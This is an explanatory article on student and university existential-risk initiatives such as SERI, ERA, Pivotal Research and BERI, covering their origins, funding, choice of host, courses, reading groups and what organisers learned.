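# Student and university existential-risk initiatives and the organisations that support them

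## What these initiatives are and how they began

A university existential-risk initiative is a programme, at or around a university, that brings students into research on dangers that could kill or permanently cripple humanity. The usual subjects are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, uncontrolled artificial intelligence and extreme climate change. A typical initiative holds talks and discussion groups during the academic year and pays a few students to work full-time on a research project in the summer. Stanford University has had one, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), since 2020. Similar programmes started in Cambridge and in Switzerland in 2021, and both have since changed substantially, including their names. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity founded in 2017, has a similar name but does administrative work for research groups at universities.

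### The basic terms

*Existential risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, defines the term to include human extinction and any collapse from which humanity could never recover. An engineered virus that left too few survivors to rebuild would be an example. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Stephen Luby, the Stanford epidemiologist who became one of SERI's two faculty leaders, described a possible collapse short of extinction in which people had lost their science and art and most could no longer read.

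A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not it threatens extinction. A pandemic that killed several hundred million people but left farms, governments and universities working would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The initiatives do not always separate the two terms. In its call for summer 2026, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative used "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" as synonyms for risks that could bring down human civilisation. Luby's course on human extinction did not class Covid-19 as a global catastrophic risk, because the disease was unlikely to alter humanity's long-term future. A teacher who used the wider definition could reasonably have classed it as one.

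In these programmes, a research fellowship is a paid, full-time position lasting about 8 to 12 weeks, in which a junior researcher carries out one project under an experienced mentor. ERA, the Cambridge programme, ran one for about 30 people in the summer of 2023. Fellows submitted an abstract at the end of the first week, presented their progress in the fifth, and gave a symposium talk and submitted their finished work in the eighth.

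Most fellows live on a stipend, a fixed sum for living costs that tax and employment law treat differently from a wage. SERI's stipend was $8,000 for ten weeks in 2026.

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money and takes legal responsibility for a project that has no charity of its own. The sponsor can sign contracts, employ staff and accept tax-deductible donations on the project's behalf. It does not supply the money, as BHL, a digital library of natural history that has a fiscal sponsor, tells its own supporters. In 2023, for example, ERA's fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity, while its funds came from Open Philanthropy, the large US grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

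### The gap between interest and a first project

Few degrees teach existential risk, and the relevant knowledge is scattered across departments that have little to do with one another. A student worried about engineered pandemics may find a virologist in one building and an arms-control scholar in another, but neither has a post for someone who wants to work across both fields. Stanford was unusual in offering a degree track, "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions", within its Science, Technology and Society major, and it created the track only around the time SERI began. According to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020), the track also covered regional disasters such as a large Bay Area earthquake.

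Luby came to the problem through teaching. The extinction course had about 100 students in its second year, more interest than Luby had expected, but a lecture course could do little for those who wanted to go further. Luby told The Stanford Daily that the talks that led to SERI were about how to build "skills and capacities" in students who took the subject seriously. In practice, that meant giving them a mentor, money to live on through the summer, and other people to work with.

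Application numbers show a shortage of places. SERI's first call, in 2020, drew scores of detailed proposals when it had money for between 10 and 20. A commenter on the forum put the figure for the 2022 Cambridge programme at 650 applications for 24 places, and ERA counted more than 600 applications the following year. These figures don't show how many fellows would otherwise have had no way into research, because one student can apply to several programmes, and the applicants strong enough to win a place are also the most likely to have persuaded a professor to supervise them anyway.

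### From 2017 to 2024

The charity, BERI, is the oldest of the four bodies. In a proposal asking Open Philanthropy for its first large grant, BERI (2017) said it had incorporated in February of that year. Andrew Critch founded it, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Its executive director was a volunteer who also worked full-time as an AI safety researcher and wanted to give it at most a day a week. It also had a part-time operations manager, a part-time computer consultant, a few contractors, and about $50,000, part of which was pledges and a loan.

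That summer Luby wrote to Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science and computing who was about to move to Stanford, and proposed that they teach a course on preventing human extinction. They first taught it in spring 2019. Open Philanthropy began to support their work that December, and Stanford launched SERI, led by Luby and Edwards, on 15 May 2020. The first summer programme opened on 22 June, and its students worked remotely because of the pandemic.

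Nandini Shiralkar, then an engineering student at Cambridge, started the next initiative, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI). *Announcing ERA* (Shiralkar, 2022) dates it to April 2021. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), now called Pivotal Research, dates from the same year. It advertised its summer 2024 fellowship as its fourth, which puts the first in 2021 if it ran one each year, and the list of writings in EA Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* also begins in August 2021.

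The Swiss founders evidently drew on Stanford's example. SERI's stated aim in 2020 was to "foster engagement from students and professors to produce meaningful work" for the future of humanity. CHERI's stated aim, preserved in the EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*, repeats this almost word for word but adds "researchers". As the model spread, new initiatives copied the name too. By the end of 2022, Shiralkar counted five organisations whose initials ended in "-ERI", and the Cambridge staff were spending time explaining which one they were.

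That was one of the reasons for the change that Shiralkar announced on 13 December 2022. The summer fellowship left CERI and became a separate non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and CERI went back to being a Cambridge student group. ERA counts the summers under the CERI name as its own and now gives its founding year as 2021, when the fellowship began, although it only became a separate organisation at the end of 2022.

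CHERI became Pivotal Research on 3 April 2024, when its work was no longer confined to Switzerland. The fellowship moved to London that summer.

### The tie to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good they can with given resources. Some of them have concluded that preventing extinction is among the most important ways to do good, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. The movement also puts unusual effort into influencing the career choices of university students. Together, these two interests made student existential-risk initiatives a fairly predictable result.

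SERI had a direct link to the effective altruism movement. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, president of the student group Stanford Effective Altruism, helped design the initiative and its summer programme. In June 2020 SERI had around 20 undergraduates, some from that group and some from the extinction course. CHERI was formally a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. The evidence for CERI is more circumstantial. Its founder announced the 2022 split on the movement's forum, and the readers who replied assumed that the founder belonged to the movement.

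Funding strengthens the connection. By June 2022, SERI had received over $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, whose grantmaking grew up alongside the movement, $125,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Open Philanthropy thus provided roughly nine-tenths of the total. It had also given ERA about $1.75 million by December 2023, according to EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*. BERI had a broader funding base. By July 2022, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had given it more than $7 million, about twice as much as Open Philanthropy had.

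The initiatives are not formally branches of the effective altruism movement, though CHERI was in its early years. SERI answered to two professors and a Stanford institute from the start, and students could join without any interest in effective altruism. BERI also keeps some distance from the movement. When it advertised for a deputy director in 2026, it wanted a deep commitment to reducing existential risk from day one but listed familiarity with effective altruism as something a new employee could learn on the job. Still, the early initiatives drew their organisers, applicants and most of their money from overlapping circles, so when one of these bodies vouches for another, its judgement may not be fully independent.

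### Initiative, research centre and support charity

An initiative such as SERI exists mainly so that students can learn how to do existential-risk research and find out whether they want to continue with it. They come for a season and leave, though some produce good papers. Outsiders often mistake these initiatives for research centres, and the names don't make the difference clear. A research centre employs academics, usually for years, and is judged by their publications. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, for example, has professors, doctoral students and its own research agenda.

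A support charity instead helps researchers with practical tasks. BERI's first jobs in 2017 were to find an event coordinator for the Berkeley centre's conference, because university staff were not available at short notice, and to lend the centre a web developer. It proposed to measure its success by how satisfied the researchers were and how many hours of their time it had saved.

A university initiative can run a programme while a separate charity handles the funds. In March 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended a $210,000 grant to the charity BERI for student stipends on SERI's summer fellowship, according to the grant note preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

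The line between a fellowship programme and a research centre can shift. ERA now describes itself as a "talent and research organisation" and offers its best fellows funded full-time positions of six months or more after the fellowship. With these longer positions, it has begun to resemble a research centre, though most fellows still stay for ten weeks.

### The four bodies in late 2026

| | SERI | ERA | Pivotal Research | BERI |
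|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Center for International Security and Cooperation, Stanford University | No university host; own office in Cambridge, UK | No university host; fellowship runs in London | No university host; staff work remotely |
| Legal form | Programme within the university | Registered charity | Organisation with its own directors, formerly a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland | US public charity |
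| Whom it serves | Current Stanford students | Anyone aged 18 or over | People entering AI safety or biosecurity research | University research groups and other projects |
| Subjects | Nuclear war, pandemics, AI, climate change and environmental damage | AI safety, governance and security; biosecurity | AI safety; defence against biological threats | AI safety, biosecurity and related fields |
| Main programme | Ten-week summer research fellowship | Ten-week ERA:AI Fellowship | Mentored research fellowship of nine weeks or more | Operational support and fiscal sponsorship |

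ERA has changed the most since it began. It started as part of a student project, then became a sponsored project of another charity. By June 2026, when it advertised for a director of operations, it was a registered charity with a board and a licence to sponsor visas. It ran one fellowship a year until 2025 and, according to ERA's *Careers*, now runs five or more programmes. Pivotal has expanded its range less. In 2026 its co-director Tilman Räuker announced a new Frontier Biodefense Fellowship alongside the original one. BERI, which was led by a volunteer in 2017, now supports more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries. Its executive director, Elizabeth Cooper, puts its 2025 grants at over $8.26 million.

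Two of the three training programmes have also narrowed what they teach. In 2023, ERA had research managers for nuclear security and climate change. It turned to AI safety and governance in 2024, and the biosecurity work it has since taken up mostly concerns the overlap between biology and AI. Pivotal's 2024 call covered only AI and biosecurity. Only SERI still invites projects on all four dangers that the Stanford course started with.

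It is also the only one of the three that is still strictly a programme for students. More than 60% of the Cambridge fellows of 2022 were undergraduates, but ERA's *About the Fellowship* now addresses researchers at any stage and professionals from law, policy, security and economics. ERA's next fellowship runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, in the middle of the academic year. Students may still apply, but ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says they will have to arrange a break from their studies.

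## Deciding whether to start one and who should host it

A student whose university has no initiative can already apply to ERA or Pivotal, which accept people from anywhere. Anyone who wants to start a programme therefore has to ask whether it would reach students the existing ones miss. A funder faced this question in 2021, when a Swiss organiser asked for money to run what became CHERI's first summer programme.

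### The Swiss grant

Naomi Nederlof, of the effective altruism group in Geneva, wanted to run a six-week research programme on global catastrophic risks for students in Switzerland. In May 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, the part of Effective Altruism Funds that pays for work on humanity's long-run prospects, announced a $34,064 grant for the programme, which would take up to ten students.

Ozzie Gooen, the guest manager who assessed the application, was unsure whether there would be enough students. Gooen believed that programmes elsewhere, including Stanford's, were taking applicants from around the world, so a strong Swiss student might go to one of those instead. In the application's favour, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had run a similar summer programme that Gooen thought was good but too small, and it was not running in 2021. Gooen also hoped that organisers in other cities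 would copy the Swiss programme if it worked.

A first run carried some risk because the planning was at an early stage and Nederlof still needed more mentors. But the Geneva group had held events before without notable problems, and ten students was a manageable number. The fund was not risking much money, at about $3,400 a student. The students arguably had more at stake, since they could lose half a summer to a badly mentored project.

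When the fund published its reasons, a reader pointed out that CHERI also accepted Swiss students studying abroad, and seemed to have opened to applicants from the rest of Europe. Gooen replied that the plan had changed because worldwide demand that summer was higher than expected. A separate grant paid for four extra students, whom other summer programmes had referred to CHERI. This suggests that existing programmes were turning away people worth funding, which was a good reason to create more places somewhere, but it doesn't show whether Switzerland had enough good students of its own.

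There was better evidence for local programmes the following summer. CHERI advertised in Swiss university newsletters, which brought in most of its applicants who were new to existential-risk research. A new fellowship at the University of Chicago advertised only to the university's students, and about two-thirds of its fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. Few of these people would have been looking for a fellowship in Cambridge or Stanford. Shiralkar thought that the Cambridge programme, which received hundreds of applications, might have selected more heavily for people who were already involved. The case for a new initiative is therefore strongest where it can reach students who have never heard of the existing ones. If most of its likely applicants have already applied to ERA, adding a few places at ERA would probably do as much good for less work.

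### Writing down the aim and the risks

Shiralkar advises anyone starting an initiative with other people to spend at least 5% of their time working out its top-level goal and its risks, and to write the results down. Shiralkar wrote such a document when founding CERI, and the team kept using it in strategy meetings. It probably became more useful as CERI grew from six people to twelve before summer 2022, because half the team had not been there when Shiralkar first chose the goal.

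The choice of host depends largely on the goal. Someone who wants to interest first-year students in nuclear policy needs a room and a mailing list, but paying twenty people from six countries to do research for a summer requires a bank account, contracts, insurance and perhaps visas. The risks for a first summer programme include a mentor dropping out in the second week, a founder graduating before the next summer, and a main donor losing interest. Some hosts would make it easier than others for the programme to survive each of these.

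### Who controls what

Four kinds of host have supported these programmes. In broad terms, their legal position and the universities' rules divide control as follows.

| Host | Who signs contracts | Who holds the money | Use of the university's name | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty-led programme in a university centre (SERI) | The university | The university, though a donor may pay part of it to an outside charity | Yes, as part of the university | The centre or the university |
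| Student society or network (CERI) | Its officers, or the university for a recognised group | The society, or the student government on its behalf | Only after registration | Its members; the university can withdraw recognition |
| Project of an outside charity (CHERI in its early years) | The charity | The charity | Factual references only | The charity's board |
| Independent non-profit (ERA and Pivotal today) | The organisation itself | The organisation itself, or a fiscal sponsor | Factual references only | Its own board |

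In practice a large donor can also close a programme by not renewing a grant, whoever the host is.

### A programme inside a university centre

When SERI launched, The Stanford Daily reported that it was an alliance of the university's Science, Technology and Society programme, global health programme and Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) with the local effective altruism community. CISAC, an established centre for security policy research, later hosted it.

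The centre provides things that students would struggle to get for themselves. According to Stanford University's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, the 2026 fellows were to have a working space in Encina Hall all summer. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) listed 16 speakers for its 2026 symposium, seven of them from Stanford or the Hoover Institution on its campus. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, argued that CISAC and Stanford gave SERI credibility and the power to bring important people together. It also argued that other leading universities might start their own initiatives if Stanford's succeeded, because their administrators watch what their peers do.

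Professors also stay longer than students. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who helped to design SERI, completed a bachelor's and a master's degree in 2020, the year it opened. Luby and Edwards, who led it then, are still listed as co-directors in Stanford University's *Our People*. But faculty leadership can also be insecure. Edwards did not have tenure at Stanford and relied on grants and gifts, and Founders Pledge told donors that $100,000 a year would cover part of the salary. An organiser seeking a faculty director should ask who pays that person's salary and when the funding ends.

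SERI also got most of its early money from one donor, and the main grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2021, was for only two years. The Long-Term Future Fund added a smaller grant, paid through BERI, partly because BERI and Open Philanthropy both wanted SERI to have more than one source of funds. Gooen, who also handled this grant, thought that a second donor would not provide an independent assessment of SERI if the fund simply trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement about which groups deserved money.

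Journalists have also criticised this dependence. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) described SERI as part of an effort by rich technology donors to recruit "an army of elite college students" against rogue AI, and noted that SERI also sponsors a student AI safety club. Luby told The Stanford Daily that Open Philanthropy had made an approach before SERI existed. Still, the first applicants proposed work on climate change more than on anything else, and SERI has continued to cover a wide range of subjects. The money may well have decided whether Stanford had an initiative at all, but it doesn't seem to have turned SERI into an AI programme.

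Having a faculty host limits an initiative in two other ways. SERI accepts only Stanford students, who must be on campus full-time, so students at nearby colleges cannot take part. It also has to follow the university's rules on purchasing, hiring and overhead.

### Two years to become an official student group

A student society is usually the cheapest host to try, because the founders need no salaries and often no professor. They do need the university's permission to use its name. Stanford Effective Altruism, the group that Jeyapragasan later led, spent more than two years trying to get official approval. *Stanford EA History and Lessons Learned* (Richard, 2015), written by one of its members, gives two reasons for the delay.

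At their first meeting, the founders may have implied that other groups were doing less good than they could. Richard was not certain of this memory, but thought the implication had made university staff very reluctant to approve the group. Staff also objected to its close ties with THINK, an outside effective altruism organisation, which contributed to the first refusal. The university eventually recognised the group as Stanford EA rather than Stanford THINK. Kelsey Piper, who had commented on a draft of Richard's account, believed staff were worried about outside organisations using the Stanford name for publicity or fundraising.

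Stanford's rules from around that time help explain the objection. In 2011–12, according to Stanford University's *Bulletin Archive*, students had to make all of a society's decisions, and only a registered society could use the Stanford name. Staff therefore had some reason to ask who was really in charge of a group named after an outside organisation. Richard thought other universities might prefer a group with a parent body, and advised founders to email the registration office before applying. An email could have spared Stanford EA at least one of its refusals.

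The group never had more than four people at a meeting in its first year, but by 2015 it was drawing 20 to 25 and meeting twice a week. In Richard's experience, many founders give up after about four meetings with only one or two other people. Low turnout in the first term is therefore a poor reason to close a society or look for another host.

### What Stanford and Cambridge allow now

Stanford now has close to 700 student groups and is selective about new ones. Its *Criteria for Approval* asks for at least ten committed students and a need that no existing group or department meets. The group's name must not be easily confused with that of an existing programme. Students who wanted to found an existential-risk society would have to explain what it would do that SERI does not, and choose a clearly different name.

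Stanford University's *Application Process & Additional Information* bars founders from using the Stanford name, holding public meetings or raising funds until they have approval. If the review committee turns them down, they can appeal or apply again the following year. An approved group spends a year on probation, during which it may not raise money off campus. Even after probation, its plans must not depend on large outside donations.

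These financial rules make a paid fellowship close to impossible for a new Stanford society. Ten stipends at SERI's 2026 rate would cost $80,000, and nearly all such money has come from outside donors. The students also cannot set up a charity alongside the society to receive it, because Stanford does not allow a recognised group to also be a tax-exempt charity that current students founded, lead or take an active part in. After a review, Stanford may let a group affiliate with a long-standing national non-profit if the non-profit supports the chapter's autonomy and insures its activities. Founders who only want a reading group have a simpler choice. Stanford University's *Student Collectives Pilot* describes an informal group with a secretary but no budget, contracts or event support.

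Cambridge's rules are looser, as student groups do not have to register and can apply at any time of year. According to the University of Cambridge's *Clubs and Societies*, founders send a constitution, a list of officers and a financial statement to the Junior Proctor, the university officer who handles student societies. A Senior Treasurer, normally a senior member of the university, must sign the accounts. A registered society may use the university's name and logo, subject to conditions, and may apply for grants. It also gets public liability cover if it has assessed the risks of its events. It must re-register by 31 December each year, and a society that misses this deadline must submit a new application.

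Students may underestimate how much insurance matters. A society that is an unincorporated association has no legal identity apart from its members, so without insurance they are themselves liable for injuries, damage and other claims. This is a minor worry for a discussion group, but a student project that handles large sums needs a legal body that can carry the liability. CERI, for example, had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy for its fellowship by mid-2022, according to EA Forum.

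The Cambridge Students' Union has a separate register, which gives societies a place at the yearly freshers' fair. To join it, a society must have current students in at least half of its committee posts, and most of its members must be current students. A society whose organisers stay on for years after graduating could fail to meet these conditions. The union can remove the online profile of a society that breaks its terms, but the society could carry on without it.

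### Hosts outside the university

CHERI avoided these rules because its host was a charity, Effective Altruism Switzerland. It could recruit at every Swiss university without registering at any of them. University newsletters carried its advertisements, which shows that an outside project can still get some practical help from universities. CHERI also had an established organisation behind it from the start, which matters when a grant is decided in spring and students arrive in summer.

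The drawback is that the parent charity makes the final decisions on budget, staff and whether the project continues. Its name also affects who takes part. A student who cares about pandemics but knows little about effective altruism may assume the programme is for members of the movement, and a professor may hesitate to mentor for the same reason. CHERI's newsletter applicants show that this doesn't deter everyone, though nobody can count the people who saw the advertisement and decided not to apply.

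An independent non-profit has the most freedom but also the most paperwork. Its directors can hire whom they like, take fellows from any country and move the programme. Shiralkar said that Cambridge was dropped from the organisation's name when ERA was formed partly because the team might want to run a similar programme in another city. Shiralkar accepted that the old name had value, and the 2023 summer programme was still to be called the "ERA Cambridge Fellowship".

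The University of Cambridge's *University rules and legal compliance* allows students to mention the university in their own ventures through statements of fact, such as that a Cambridge student founded the venture or that Cambridge professors will speak at its events, provided that they do not imply endorsement. This is enough for most fellowships, because applicants mainly want to know who the mentors are, and an independent programme can state this as fact.

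The staff of a new non-profit have to arrange their own accounts, insurance, payroll and office. Even with a fiscal sponsor, they need someone who is good at administration and wants to do it.

### From student school to faculty laboratory in Chicago

A programme can also start with students and later come under a professor. The University of Chicago's programme seems to be an example, though its history is more complicated than its change of name suggests.

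The Chicago School of Existential Risk advertised a 12-week summer fellowship in AI and biosecurity on the website of the university's student effective altruism group. In June 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $207,000 over 18 months for it. The money went to the university, so even then the students did not have full control.

Meanwhile two professors, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans, were working on their own plan. In spring 2021 they taught a course called Are We Doomed? to more than 75 students. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, the course was a test for an Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), which Holz was still planning in 2023. He wanted the lab to teach students about existential risks whatever careers they chose, a broader aim than training researchers.

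The two strands then joined. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, announced $380,000 for XLab (*The University of Chicago*, 2023). The money would fund a postdoctoral fellowship, undergraduate courses and a summer research fellowship, with a minor in existential risk studies as the eventual goal. When Open Philanthropy recommended a further $285,000 for the summer fellowship, it called the programme the Existential Risk Laboratory, "formerly known as" the Chicago School of Existential Risk. The University of Chicago's *Daniel Holz* lists Holz as the laboratory's founding director.

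The student fellowship became part of the faculty-led laboratory, but Holz's plan for the laboratory came from the course and would probably have gone ahead without the fellowship. The students contributed a working summer programme that already had a funder, and the professors could add courses and a postdoctoral post, which a student group cannot create.

The fellowship has continued, and *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* advertised a ten-week version for 2026. The fellowship's funding is now mixed, like SERI's. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for it totalling $380,800. The university received $244,728 of this, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025), which leaves about $136,000 for BERI. Founders elsewhere could copy the sequence by running one student-led summer while looking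 for a professor who already teaches the subject.

### Matching the host to the aim

An organiser could use these cases to choose a host, and should consider changing hosts if one of the warning signs appears in the first year.

| Main aim | Most suitable host | Early signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether students on one campus are interested; hold talks and reading groups | Student society | The plans depend on a large outside grant; every organiser graduates in the same summer; staff keep asking who controls the group |
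| Offer courses and a yearly fellowship to one university's students | Faculty-led programme in a university centre | The professors lend their names but make no decisions; the director's salary runs out with the current grant; most good applicants come from other universities |
| Test a summer programme quickly, with students from several universities | Project of an outside charity | Applicants think they must share the charity's views; the programme's budget overtakes that of its parent; the two disagree about whom it is for |
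| Run a fellowship for people from anywhere, with permanent staff | Independent non-profit | Nobody on the team wants to do the accounts; organisers have no time left for fellows; applicants believe that a university runs the programme |

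## Bringing students in through courses, reading groups and conferences

Once an initiative has a host, its organisers need students who know enough to propose a research project. A student might take a course for credit, join a reading group for several weeks, meet one-on-one with an organiser, go to a conference and then apply for a summer fellowship. Students can skip any of these steps, and most who take the first never reach the last. Some stop because they have learned what they wanted to know. Others leave because they can't follow the discussion, have too much homework or feel that someone is recruiting them.

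### Stanford's course on human extinction

When Luby and Edwards first taught Preventing Human Extinction in 2019, they expected about 40 students and got almost 100, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). The course, then listed as THINK 65, was part of the first-year curriculum and satisfied two general degree requirements, so it could attract students who would not have gone to a club meeting about existential risk.

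*Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), the syllabus for the second year, scheduled two lectures and two small discussion classes a week for ten weeks. Pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and AI had two lectures each. The other eleven lectures dealt with questions common to all four, such as why people don't take extinction seriously, how to forecast events that have never happened, and whether it matters if humanity dies out sooner rather than later.

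Luby thought academic papers alone would not help students picture a nuclear winter, so the reading list included stories by Ray Bradbury, Margaret Atwood and David Mitchell. Luby hoped fiction would counter availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. Edwards made a point of discussing possible solutions alongside every problem.

Written work made up 60% of the grade and consisted of a single term-long project. Students handed in an annotated bibliography in April, an essay on "pathway and obstacles" in May, then a revision memo with an outline, and a final paper in June. They also reviewed one another's work in small groups. The Stanford Daily reported that one student studied a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and another studied how an AI system with the wrong goals could cause human extinction. The project was good preparation for a research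 fellowship, because students had to choose a narrow question, read what others had written and revise their answer after criticism.

By 2023 Luby had rearranged the AI lessons to help students see the risks as imminent, while Edwards still considered climate change the bigger threat. Students could see from the two professors' disagreement that well-informed people rank the dangers differently.

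Most students who take a course do not stay involved after the term ends. Almost 200 students had enrolled in THINK 65 by June 2020. Some of them helped to start SERI and design the first summer programme, but they were only part of SERI's small student team, so at most about one in ten of the course's students had joined it. That is a respectable share for an organisation only a few weeks old, and the professors were not trying to turn every student into a researcher, as their syllabus also covered the responsibilities of ordinary citizens.

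The course is now called COLLEGE 107, and Stanford STS's *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)* lists it for spring 2027 under Luby. It is a core course for the degree track that grew out of it. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* also lists newer introductions to AI safety and AI governance, so students who want to go further no longer have to study outside scheduled courses.

### Eight weeks of reading in Cambridge

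Stafforini's *Courses on longtermism* lists related courses at Chicago, Harvard, Yale, Oxford and Groningen. Students elsewhere usually depend on a reading group. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) ran one in early 2022 called the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC), and published the curriculum that August in *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)*. Participants read for eight weeks and met weekly for an hour and a half with a facilitator, who didn't have to be an expert.

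| Week | Stanford, THINK 65 (2020) | Cambridge, ERIC (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview; problems with no permanent solution | Main ideas of the field; a short extract from critics |
| 2 | Natural pandemics; synthetic biology | Natural risks, nuclear war and climate change |
| 3 | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter; arms control | Engineered pandemics; how to reason about future risks |
| 4 | Limits of the planet; climate change | AI with goals that conflict with human ones |
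| 5 | Prospects for AI; biases in thinking about extinction | Lasting dystopias; risks nobody has thought of yet |
| 6 | Superintelligent AI; forecasting | Forecasting and decision-making |
| 7 | Complex systems; combining many partial solutions | Longtermism and rival frameworks, including critics |
| 8 | Whether to try to prevent extinction | Careers and next steps |
| 9 | Making large problems manageable; resilience | |
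| 10 | Fiction; personal choices | |

Stanford's course spent a week each on nuclear war and climate change, while ERIC covered both, along with natural risks, in a single week. This left ERIC more time for the distant future. ERIC ended with a discussion of careers, while Stanford's students finished by submitting a research paper. ERIC's participants did some exercises but no project of their own, so any who applied for a fellowship would have had broad knowledge of the field but little practice in research.

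CERI wanted to introduce existential risk without explicitly linking it to any philosophy, partly to reach students whom an effective altruism label might not attract. The reading list was less neutral, and drew often on two Oxford philosophers. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* appeared in five of the eight weeks, and work by Nick Bostrom in four. The critical reading was *Democratising Risk*, a paper on the drawbacks of what it calls the "techno-utopian approach" to the subject. Students read its introduction in week 1, which took about five of the roughly 140 minutes of core reading and video, and returned to it in week 7.

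One reader of the published curriculum said that all of it except just under half of week 7 was longtermist, meaning that it put the very long-run future first, and asked whether CERI was offering an even-handed introduction or recruiting. Shiralkar replied that independence from effective altruism hadn't really been the aim and that the announcement could have put this better. Another organiser agreed that Ord and Bostrom took up too much space, and asked for suggestions. A second critic suggested several readings, including work on horizon scanning and a reply to Bostrom's "vulnerable world" essay. This critic thought Bostrom's essay came close to advocating global surveillance.

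The critics were largely right about the list, because students spent six weeks on readings that mostly assumed the view under dispute before they properly discussed the main objections to it. Stanford's list drew on more fields, from the psychology of Daniel Kahneman to the political economy of Elinor Ostrom, and an organiser without a professor could still use much of it.

### What a Stanford organiser learned

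*Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (Jeyapragasan, 2021) gives the fullest account of how one of these student groups grew. Stanford EA had effectively one organiser until 2019. According to a 2022 interview by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Jeyapragasan then got a grant to run it for 20 hours a week, but spent about 40 hours a week organising, reading and meeting people while completing a master's degree. Jeyapragasan thought 10 to 20 hours would be enough to run a good introductory reading group and talk individually with promising members.

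The clearest lesson was that small groups worked better than large ones. Stanford EA first put 15 to 20 participants into one weekly discussion with catered food, and only one of them became more involved, largely through a friendship with an organiser. It then switched to groups of two to five participants per organiser, and found that three worked best. Attendance improved and more people did the reading. Afterwards, five to ten participants usually wanted to do more, and one to three a term became committed organisers.

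Jeyapragasan also advised other groups to prefer recurring events to one-off talks, although the old Stanford EA had held weekly discussions for years without gaining any committed members. The important difference was probably that the new programme expected people to attend and prepare. Jeyapragasan also found that students responded much better to publicity about careers than about donations. Many had little money to give, and nearly all were wondering what to do after university.

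Jeyapragasan counted about ten people who, by August 2021, had gone from knowing little about effective altruism to planning their careers around it. SERI was running a summer programme for 70 people. These are an organiser's own figures, and they leave out the people the group put off. Several things also changed at once, since the group had a paid organiser, advertised hard and moved online during the pandemic.

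As an undergraduate, Jeyapragasan went to a few Stanford EA meetings but stayed away for about three years afterwards, having found the conversation stimulating but intimidatingly fast and often having homework due the next day. In 2019, a place at an organisers' retreat opened up only because another member couldn't go. Jeyapragasan later ran the group, although that early attendance gave no sign of it.

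This experience partly explains Jeyapragasan's enthusiasm for individual conversations. Students who learn what opportunity cost means in a reading group can work out over lunch with an organiser what it implies for their own summer plans. Organisers have time for a limited number of these lunches, so they have to decide whom to invite.

### From an online conference to a symposium

SERI's student organisers and Jeyapragasan also ran an online conference on existential risks. By their count, it drew over 1,000 people from more than 50 countries, which shows interest well beyond Stanford, though joining a video call takes little commitment.

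SERI has since moved to smaller, in-person events. It published proceedings of its 2023 and 2024 conferences and then held one-day symposia. The 2025 symposium was free, with 180 places and a live stream, according to *Register for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI)*. In-person registration for the next one, on 3 April 2026, filled in advance.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative filled most of its 2026 symposium with talks and panels by senior people on weapons of mass destruction, biodefence, energy and AI, and scheduled a student poster session and tables for campus clubs during the lunch hour. The announcement, *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, presented the chance to see student research as something new. A first-year student at such an event learns how specialists argue and may find a future mentor, but can easily go home without speaking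 to anyone. The lunch hour may be more useful to an organiser than the panels, because newcomers can use it to sign up for a group that will meet again.

### What later organisers agreed on

By 2024 about 70 campus groups worked only on AI safety, up from almost none a few years earlier. Many had grown out of effective altruism groups. Organisers from 13 groups shared their experiences that summer. Groups at seven universities wrote retrospectives, and in August about 15 organisers met at a workshop, where they voted on 21 claims, some by lopsided margins, and discussed eight of them.

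| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 |
| Participants should do the readings during the session | 9 | 2 |
| Introductory programmes should accept under half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
| Research projects are a good next step after the introduction | 7 | 5 |
| Groups should not change the standard AI safety curriculum much | 6.5 | 6 |
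| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, even if it sounds like doom | 3.5 | 8 |
| It is fine to share social events with the campus effective altruism group | 3.5 | 9 |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Even introductory programmes should include practical work, such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |

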